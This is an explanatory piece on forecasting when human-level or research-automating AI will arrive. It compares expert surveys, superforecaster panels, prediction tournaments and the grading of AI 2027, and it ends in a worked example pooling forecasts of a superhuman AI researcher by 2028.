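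Individual forecasts get more attention than panel forecasts but usually contain less information. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This revolution is happening in years, not decades’*, reports that Dan Schulman, the chief executive of the telephone company Verizon, expects AGI within 18 months, or by the end of March 2028 counting from September 30, 2026. The forecast gives a deadline without a probability, so readers can't tell whether Schulman is 55% or 95% sure. He also doesn't run an AI developer. For both reasons, his forecast adds little to the evidence he presumably shares with other executives.

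Leaders of AI developers know about unreleased models, but their predictions also help them raise money and hire people. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of these leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

Staff have similar knowledge and a smaller public role. Sacher and colleagues found that more than half of Anthropic's staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. Some of this gap probably reflects differences in the work rather than in views about AI. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said that tasks suited to AI take them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of US adults. Even if programmers and nurses agreed completely about the technology, programmers would be right to expect their own jobs to be automated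 earlier.

Kokotajlo and colleagues give some weight to researchers at AI companies who predict that AI will soon take over AI research. They point out that if nobody at the companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. But such predictions are weaker evidence for automated coding by 2029 than their absence would be against it. Suppose there is a 95% chance of hearing them if automated coding is coming by 2029, and an 80% chance if it isn't, because optimists work at AI companies either way. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2 for hearing such predictions and 0.25 for hearing none.

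Interviews suggest that researchers' expectations vary with where they work. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. They largely agreed that AI would first speed up programming, then handle parts of a research project while people direct it, and finally complete whole cycles of research alone. They disagreed widely about when this would happen and how fast progress would then be, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. This may be because the staff know something the academics don't, or because people who believe in explosive growth are keener to work at those companies, but interviews alone can't establish which.

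### The sceptics' case

Sceptics in 2026 generally accept that AI has improved, but they question whether this improvement will lead to human-level capabilities as soon as short-timeline forecasts predict. Their arguments challenge different claims.

Brooks's objection is about the physical world. In July 2026 he still saw no solid demonstration of a robot that could help an elderly person out of bed. If he is right about how slowly robots are improving, HLMI is a long way off, because it includes every physical task. His argument hardly applies to a SAR, which needs no body, unless a SAR could go on to solve robotics quickly.

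Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to dispute the short-timeline forecasts themselves. If the slow growth he found at OpenAI is real and applies to Anthropic too, a SAR in 2027 is unlikely.

Another argument against rapid acceleration is that AI can't hurry some steps in research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and that it takes a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, making the other half instantaneous only doubles the speed. People who expect rapid acceleration reply that better researchers choose better experiments and need fewer of them. METR's assessment gives this reply some support, since Anthropic seems to have sped up without running out of computing power for experiments, but the assessment doesn't show how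 far the acceleration can go.

### Why the dates differ by decades

| Forecast | Date of the answers | Target | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| Adamczewski, same survey | October 2023 | HLMI and full automation, pooled | 2073 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| The panel's experts | April to May 2026 | The panel's AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 |
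| The panel's superforecasters | April to May 2026 | The panel's AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| Prediction markets, from Sarma and colleagues | Early 2026 | AGI, variously defined | 2030s |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR, without a deliberate slowdown | 2027 |

Definitions explain some of the spread, but how much depends on how fast a person expects progress to be. Suppose one target requires ten times the time horizon of another, which is 3.3 doublings. Someone who expects a doubling every four months would put the harder target 13 months later, while someone who expects progress to slow to a doubling every three years would put it 10 years later. Lifland and colleagues might therefore put months between a SAR and TED-AI, while a researcher surveyed in 2023 could reasonably put decades between two targets that sound alike.

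Many of those researchers did not expect AI's help with research to speed up progress very quickly. Their median answer gave a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a short interval between a SAR and TED-AI depends on roughly this kind of speedup from AI's help with research.

The age of the answers matters too. Respondents in 2023 had not seen a reasoning model, and the panel answered months before METR's report on Anthropic. But forecasters differ in how much they respond to new information. Over nine months in which AI improved a great deal, 74% of the panel's returning members stayed within one point of their earlier forecast of AI's impact. The AI Futures Project moved its dates by a year or more twice in 2026. Comparing their dates doesn't show whether the panel is too slow to change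 its mind or the AI Futures Project is overreacting to the latest report.

Superforecasters are not consistently more cautious than experts. They gave slightly earlier dates than experts for AGI and for eight-hour tasks, but in a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they were more cautious than specialists in AI forecasting. The specialists gave a 20% chance that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters gave 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, so part of the disagreement was about what AI would be able to do, not only about what would follow. The "experts" also differ between studies. The standing panel includes economists and policy researchers, while the pilot study asked people who forecast AI for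 a living.

The deepest disagreement is probably over whether progress on benchmarks carries over to ordinary work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, who judged AI's attempts at over 6,000 text-based tasks from real jobs. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, their success rate was above 70%.

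AI started from a much higher level on these tasks than on METR's, where the best models of mid-2024 had 50% time horizons well under an hour. It then improved more slowly. The rise from 60% to 70% over five quarters multiplied the odds of success by 1.56. Four more increases by the same factor, each over five quarters, would bring the success rate to about 93% in the third quarter of 2030, within the 88 to 97% that Mertens and colleagues project for most text-based tasks by 2030.

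Both sides can find support in these results. Improvement was broad rather than confined to a few kinds of task, which counts against the view that AI is merely learning to pass tests. But success meant "minimally sufficient quality", a far lower standard than beating nine in ten professionals, and the tasks were limited to those a language model could attempt in text. At a 93% success rate, an AI doing 20 such tasks a day would still fail at one or two, and somebody would have to identify the failures. Mertens and colleagues also project the trend to 2030 without the further acceleration that Lifland and colleagues rely on. If AI research is speeding up as METR estimates, workers' ratings of models released since late 2025 should rise faster than this trend. If those ratings keep rising at the old pace while benchmark scores rise much faster, the panel's later dates will look more reasonable.

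## Checking how earlier forecasts fared

Many older or shorter-range AI forecasts can already be checked, unlike a forecast that human-level AI will arrive in 2050. Most of the famous ones failed because AI progressed more slowly than the forecasters expected. When numerical forecasts from the 2020s were wrong, AI had more often progressed faster than expected, at least on tests.

### Predictions that were too early

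In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. The theorem arguably came in 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra, though by a stricter standard it came only with the results of 2026. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That capability is close to HLMI, and machines still lack it four decades after the deadline.

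Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts' predictions closely resembled other people's, and predictions that had already failed closely resembled those still open. This suggests that the predictors had little information about the date. If people keep saying "in 20 years", one of them may eventually be right, so the past failures don't show that the next such prediction will fail too. People who expect human-level AI in 200 years have little reason to announce it, so public predictions probably lean towards early dates.

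In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still train radiologists. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Radiologists also examine patients, carry out procedures and advise other doctors, so even an AI that read images perfectly would not replace them.

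Driverless cars arrived, but much later and in smaller numbers than their promoters had predicted. In 2016, Lyft co-founder John Zimmer predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small service in one city in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Waymo's cars now carry passengers in several cities, so anyone who concluded from the missed deadlines that driverless taxis would never work was also wrong.

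Company leaders have since made equally bold claims about AI in general. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) recalls that in March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That had not happened by September. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as missed:

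- Hinton's about radiologists
- Amodei's about code
- Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The fifth, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came true.

The one-in-five success rate counts a forecast that was six months early the same as one that was 40 years early. Altman also wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce, which is hard to mark as simply wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened by October 2026 and found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. He suggests expecting six to 18 months when they say six. By that rule, Amodei's 90% figure should have been reached between September 2025 and September 2026.

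### Researchers who were right and then wrong

AI Impacts' surveys of researchers also asked about 32 specific milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Of the milestones that had already happened or whose predicted date had passed, the 352 researchers in the 2016 survey had predicted six too early and six too late. They correctly predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

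The forecasts in the 2022 survey, which used the same questions, were much less accurate. Nine of the milestones happened earlier than the median forecast, and none happened later. Respondents had expected five of those nine to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT achieved them about three months after the survey. Respondents also predicted that AI would not be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although a program had reached that level in 2019.

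Alexander thinks many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for an easy, medium or hard problem. Someone who always says "six years" about a medium problem will seem accurate in one survey and inaccurate in the next. If respondents had held firm beliefs about dates, their median dates would have stayed the same between 2016 and 2022 unless they learned something new. If they had only been choosing reasonable-sounding delays, the dates would have moved six years later, but the typical date moved three years later.

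The median forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. AI did it in 2026, 11 years earlier than even the later survey's median. Respondents to the 2016 survey also expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021 and to win at the video game Angry Birds by 2020, but neither had happened when Alexander graded the forecasts.

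### Benchmark contests, 2021 to 2023

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tested forecasters more formally. In August 2021 he paid for a contest on Hypermind, a site where professional forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. They forecast the best score on each of four benchmarks, some of them built by his group, at the end of June in each of the next four years. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results.

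The largest miss was on MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests. The best score in 2021 was 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. AI also did somewhat better than forecast at recognising actions in videos, but somewhat worse at classifying images altered to fool it.

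The contest's website limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may explain part of the MMLU miss but can't explain all of the MATH miss. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which used software without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the best score in 2026 would be above 50.3%, a level AI reached in 2022.

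The MATH result is less clear evidence than it looks, because the 50.3% score came out on the day the question closed. The previous best was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Benchmark scores can jump when a company publishes a new model, so a single score is weak evidence of whether a forecaster understood the underlying trend.

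A year later, the forecasts were better. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%. This fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast he had published in July 2022, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result fell at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus community did slightly better. The MATH result was within the range Hypermind's forecasters gave, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range for that benchmark.

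Steinhardt ranked AI experts above superforecasters, but the ranking is tentative because it rests on only two benchmarks and he had to judge both groups partly by what Metaculus then expected for 2024. The year before, experts had seemed to him worse than professional forecasters, based on hallway conversations. He suspects that experts do better when they have to write down a number and have some money at stake.

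### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested the same two groups on a larger scale. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast 172 questions about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear war, and tried to persuade each other. By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

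| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, the experts had expected the olympiad gold in 2030, so it came roughly five years early.

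If these four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' at about 1 in 500. But the same improvement in language models drove all four. A forecaster who underestimated that improvement would get every question wrong, so the results in the table are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

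Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Expecting little change seems to have helped the superforecasters with hydrogen but hurt them with AI.

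Individual forecasters in either group also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but even the median didn't beat extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Still, anyone forecasting next year's benchmark scores should probably start by extending the current trend, and depart from it only for a good reason.

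Both groups also seem to have badly underestimated spending. According to a 2023 review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, they expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. Altman said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million.

### Forecasts that AI passed early

The institute's current panel has repeated some of the tournament's errors. Todd joined it in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most members. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average member's forecast. AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

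The time-horizon forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* were also too low. METR's May measurement of 3.1 hours exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 (3 hours) and nearly reached the experts' (3.4) and superforecasters' (3.5). In October, Todd thought his own forecast of six hours was on track.

Forecasters did worst on research mathematics. According to Todd, the median respondent to AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a wider gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to make new discoveries. Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours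 AI-Assisted by 2030* reports that the panel's experts gave a 20% chance to AI solving one of the prize problems, or substantially helping to, by 2030. Their forecast was better than the other two, and it was not necessarily wrong, since events given a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

### The survey for 2025

People who follow AI closely were better at forecasting benchmark results. Between November 30, 2024, and January 20, 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions, and Epoch AI later compared the answers with the outcomes. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

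| Question | Value respondents saw | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = a strong human solution) | About 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: computer-security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 41% |
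| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, with errors in both directions. The forecast for Cybench was the least accurate. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on hacking, because such scores would attract scrutiny.

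The median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was close to the outcome because it combined two groups that erred in opposite directions. The median was about 30 percentage points too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3's score, and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The later group probably overreacted to a single impressive result. A slightly different mix of early and late answers would have moved the combined median away from the outcome.

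The survey gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure for revenue. The three companies' annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which would still have been too low, so the out-of-date figure explains only a small part of the error.

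Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. For the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which is fairly good calibration. For revenue, the quantity respondents understood least, only 58% did, so they were overconfident about it.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421, reviewed her own answers on Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated AI's scores on nearly every benchmark and forecast revenue of about $17 billion. Her forecasts for the end of 2026 then underestimated AI's progress. She expected a FrontierMath score of about 80%, which AI passed by September. She was also about 80% sure that AI would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May seems to have met that standard, though a strict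 judge might ask how much of the paper AI wrote.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* contains dozens of predictions precise enough to check. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events. For each measurable quantity, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated the actual pace of change as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. The overall figure was about 65%. By July, with more data, their preliminary figure was about 75%. At that pace, a change that the scenario placed nine months ahead would take about 12 months.

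The individual results vary a great deal:

- **Software repair.** The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- **Valuation.** The scenario had an AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October.
- **Time horizon.** Progress was at 104% of the intended pace, but at 66% of the pace in the graph the project had published, which contained an error.

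The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by grouping similar predictions and then averaging the groups. Giving every prediction equal weight would raise the pace to a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. They explain why they prefer the lower figure, but it is still a rough number.

They also judged most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 to be on pace, such as its description of agents as impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice. These judgments are less reliable because the graders wrote the scenario. For example, the scenario described agents taking instructions through workplace chat programs. The graders didn't think this had happened much, but they judged the spirit of the prediction to be correct.

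Todd estimates that progress has run at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and calls it one of the most accurate forecasts. It forecast that the leading AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, and Anthropic had around $65 billion. But the scenario's central claim is that AI will take over AI research and then become superintelligent during 2027. Accurate predictions of revenue and test scores support the early part of the scenario much more than the later part, which depends on how AI research progresses once people no longer do it.

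### Who was wrong about what

In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd says he underestimated it too. The outcomes of three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated range, and AI did much better than he expected in the other two. He explains that growth had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether the faster rate would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one.

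Forecasting errors depend on what someone is forecasting. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out when he pooled all the questions, leaving no sign of bias.

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most people expected, including those who expected rapid progress in AI. Todd reports that superforecasters predicted revenue of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, and that the companies passed $100 billion in July. His own forecast of $225 billion for all leading AI companies may turn out too high. Revenue is evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't show that AI can do a whole job, since a company may pay for a tool that saves each employee an hour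 a day.

Forecasts about jobs have a different record. Todd and most of the forecasters he discusses expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and he thinks they were right. AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, slightly more than a typical forecast of 4%. The worst errors came from people who predicted that AI would soon replace a particular occupation. Hinton and the makers of driverless cars saw AI do the central task well and underestimated the rest of the job.

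Progress on physical tasks, such as laundry and taxis, has mostly been slower than forecast. This matters most for forecasts of HLMI. A forecaster who responds to recent underestimates of AI's progress in mathematics by making every predicted date earlier could expect robots too soon, as forecasters did in 2016.

Politics and culture may be the hardest things to forecast. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the future. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical predictions held up, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves while reasoning and later become agents. Its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions mostly failed. Nardo argues that these matters will increasingly determine what happens with AI, so a good record of forecasting capabilities will be worth less. A deliberate slowdown, which the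 AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes won't happen, would be one such political event.

### From next year's scores to distant dates

The people who forecast 2025 best did not agree on when human-level AI would arrive. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions than people who expected it by 2030, with averages of 0.059 and −0.014. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, so a difference that small could easily be chance.

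Part of the reason is that two people can expect the same test scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. One of their main disagreements is over how well benchmarks measure progress towards it. Another year of rising scores can't settle this, because both expected the rise.

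The survey is a weak test of long timelines, though, because about 90% of its respondents expected HLMI by 2040. It mostly compared people with short timelines to people with fairly short ones, so it provides almost no evidence about the accuracy of someone who expects HLMI in 2100.

The tournament's participants had more varied views, and the result was similar. The Forecasting Research Institute divided them into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and found no consistent link between accuracy and views about long-term risks. But those views were about how likely a catastrophe is by 2100, not when AI will match people. Someone could expect human-level AI in 2030 and still think a catastrophe very unlikely.

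Prieto found that Metaculus forecasts made two years ahead were no less accurate than those made less than a year ahead. That is mildly encouraging, but forecasters looking two years ahead can often rely on an existing trend, while those looking 25 years ahead have to assume something about what happens when the trend ends.

A failed short-range forecast can still undermine a long-range forecast that depends on it. Suppose that in 2022 someone expected AI to do research-level mathematics in 2037 and robots to master all physical work 23 years later, giving HLMI in 2060. AI did mathematics at that level in 2026. If they had expected mathematical AI to design the robots, they should now move HLMI to about 2049. If they had expected robots to improve independently, they can keep 2060. Anyone who forecasts a distant date can check which case matches their reasoning.

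The tournament's next questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does affirm it, the likelihood ratio will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1. A "no" would therefore hardly distinguish the two groups, though people would probably report it as a victory for the sceptics.

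### Who chooses the questions

Someone scoring forecasts can make almost any group of forecasters look good or bad by choosing which questions to score. Suppose forecasters underestimate 70% of benchmark results and 30% of other results. In a survey with equal numbers of both kinds of question, they will underestimate half the time and appear unbiased. If four in five questions are about benchmarks, they will underestimate 62% of the time, and the survey's headline may be that AI keeps beating expectations.

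Most of those who check AI forecasts have views of their own. AI Forecast Ledger looks for the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average. Epoch AI describes the AI Digest survey as tracking something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, and about half the survey's questions are on benchmarks related to AI research. Critics accused a 2025 article by Todd of repeating company hype, so he has a reason to notice that events moved faster than it predicted.

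Benchmarks also have a selection problem. Researchers design them to be too hard for current AI but not hopeless, and drop them when scores approach the maximum, so a new benchmark is likely to show fast improvement for a while. Nobody writes a yearly forecasting question about whether AI can look after a toddler, partly because it would be hard to score.

Scorekeepers have some discretion in scoring forecasts even after the questions are fixed. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would rate one of its models as a high risk for helping people create biological or similar weapons. OpenAI then changed its rating system. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved, but the final scoring counted it as a "yes". The median forecast for "yes" had been only 30%, so this scoring added a case of respondents underestimating AI.

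These problems make overall percentages such as "one in five came true" nearly useless, but they distort comparisons less when the questions were written in advance. The tournament's organisers fixed their questions in 2022, before anyone knew whether AI would win an olympiad gold in 2025 or 2035. If progress had stalled, the same four AI questions would have favoured the superforecasters.

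## Combining impressions with forecasts, and keeping score

Someone who has watched a few demonstrations and read a few forecasts still has to decide what to believe. A careful way to do it has five steps:

1. Fix what has to happen, and by when.
2. Collect forecasts of that event, or of events close to it.
3. Weight them by how well they match the question and by their makers' past accuracy, then pool them into one number.
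4. Adjust for evidence that appeared after the forecasts.
5. State a probability, with a range that shows how far debatable choices could move it.

The third and fourth steps need some arithmetic, and the choice of method can change the answer a great deal.

### Pooling forecasts

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 3% chance and another, equally trustworthy, gives it 60%. One common way to combine the forecasts is to average them, which gives 31.5%. The other is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. The odds are 0.031 and 1.5, so the pooled odds are 0.215, a probability of about 18%.

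The average makes sense if one of the forecasters understands the subject correctly and nobody can tell which. The right answer is then equally likely to be 3% or 60%, which averages to 31.5%. Averaging also limits the damage from one overconfident person. If the first forecaster had said 0.1%, the average would still be 30%, but the geometric mean of the odds would give under 4%. A single forecast of zero would make the geometric mean zero.

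One argument for using the geometric mean of the odds is that a forecaster may have good reasons for saying 0.1% instead of 3%. The odds differ by a factor of about 30, which a simple average almost ignores. The geometric mean also handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose two forecasters say 3% and 60%, and then both learn something that triples their odds. Their forecasts become 8.5% and 82%, which average 45%. Averaging the original forecasts and then tripling the odds gives 58%. The geometric mean gives 39% in either order.

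For AI timelines, a simple average of forecasts is probably a better default than the geometric mean of their odds, because forecasters disagree mostly about which account of AI progress is right. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, also describes simple averaging as a strong baseline. The choice hardly matters when forecasts are close. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that, in the pilot study mentioned earlier, the median probability of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. The simple average of these medians is 14%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 13%. When the two methods give very different answers, both are worth reporting.

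### Updating on a demonstration

Suppose a hospital manager gives a 20% chance that by the end of 2030 AI will be able to do all the hospital's office work. The manager then sees an AI system draw up a month's staff rota. If this success is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 43%. If the likelihood ratio is only 1.14, the figure calculated earlier for the best of 20 hidden attempts, the probability rises to 22%.

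A ratio of 3 is high for a claim about the future. In the earlier example, one unselected success was nine times as likely from the strong system as from the weak one, but that ratio concerns only today's system. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 60% chance that today's system is strong if the 2030 claim is true, and a 40% chance if it is false. The success then has a 58% chance of occurring if the claim is true and a 42% chance if it is false. The ratio for the 2030 claim is only 1.4, so the estimate rises from 20% to 26%.

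People seldom publish their likelihood ratios, but readers can calculate the combined ratio from forecasts made before and after seeing the evidence. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised his chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, though he called his guesses unstable. That increase implies a combined ratio of roughly 2.4 for everything that had impressed him.

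#### Counting evidence twice

If a forecaster has already seen a demonstration, their forecast already reflects it. Suppose they watched the rota system last week and now give the claim a 60% chance. A reader who adopts that forecast, watches the same demonstration and triples the odds will reach 82%, despite knowing nothing the forecaster didn't. Checking whether the forecast came before the demonstration prevents most such mistakes.

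Forecasters also rely on each other, which readers can't tell from the dates. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues explained that Kokotajlo had set one input to his forecast, the doubling time of AI's help to programmers, partly by deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt. Someone who pools the forecasts of all three counts some of the same opinions more than once.

#### Surprises that a forecast already includes

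A forecast should already account for the news its author expects. Suppose someone gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and is waiting for a report on AI progress. They think there is a 40% chance that the report will be impressive, which would raise their estimate to 45%. An unimpressive report must then lower it to 20%, because 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 20% = 30%. If they can't imagine any result that would lower their estimate, they should raise it before the report comes out.

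Mowshowitz criticizes people who moved their forecast dates after METR's report on Anthropic, asking what findings they had expected given what the companies were already telling the public about their pace. The criticism is fair to anyone who had expected those findings, but less fair to the AI Futures Project, whose most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration the group inferred from the report. A result that improbable should change a forecast a lot, though one can still argue that the original probability was too low.

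For the same reason, a good forecaster's dates shouldn't drift steadily in one direction. Someone who makes the same kind of correction five times in a row should have made a larger one at the start. FutureSearch (2026), a company that makes AI forecasting systems, describes how the forecasters behind *AI 2027* moved towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, and how two of them moved back towards earlier dates in early 2026. Reversals like this are what one would expect from people who respond to evidence, even if they can look indecisive.

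### One question from start to finish

One question to forecast is whether a SAR will exist by the end of 2028. If governments or companies slow development and none appears by then, the answer is no.

Several recent forecasts address nearly the same question. Greenblatt's has the same deadline and nearly the same event. Mowshowitz wrote in November that it would be surprising, but not shocking, if nobody slowed down and nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. He gave no number, but 75% is a reasonable reading. Lifland and colleagues think a SAR will likely arrive in 2027, so their probability of one by the end of 2028 must be well over half, and 75% is again a guess. METR's pilot study concerns a related event. The expert panel's version of AGI is too different to use here.

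Kokotajlo's 50% chance from August matches the question exactly, but he replaced it in November, and using both would count him twice.

Some of these forecasts came before METR's report on Anthropic. Suppose a reader thinks that report was twice as likely if a SAR is coming by the end of 2028 as if one isn't. They double the odds of the older forecasts and leave the November ones unchanged. They also give the pilot study half the weight of the others, because it is old and asks about a different event, and because superforecasters have underestimated AI progress the most.

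| Forecast | Stated chance | After METR's report | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in METR's pilot, 2025 | 8% | 15% | 1 |
| Experts in the same pilot | 20% | 33% | 1 |
| Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, 2026 | Just under 30% | 46% | 2 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | About 75%, no number given | 75% | 2 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | About 75%, no number given | 75% | 2 |

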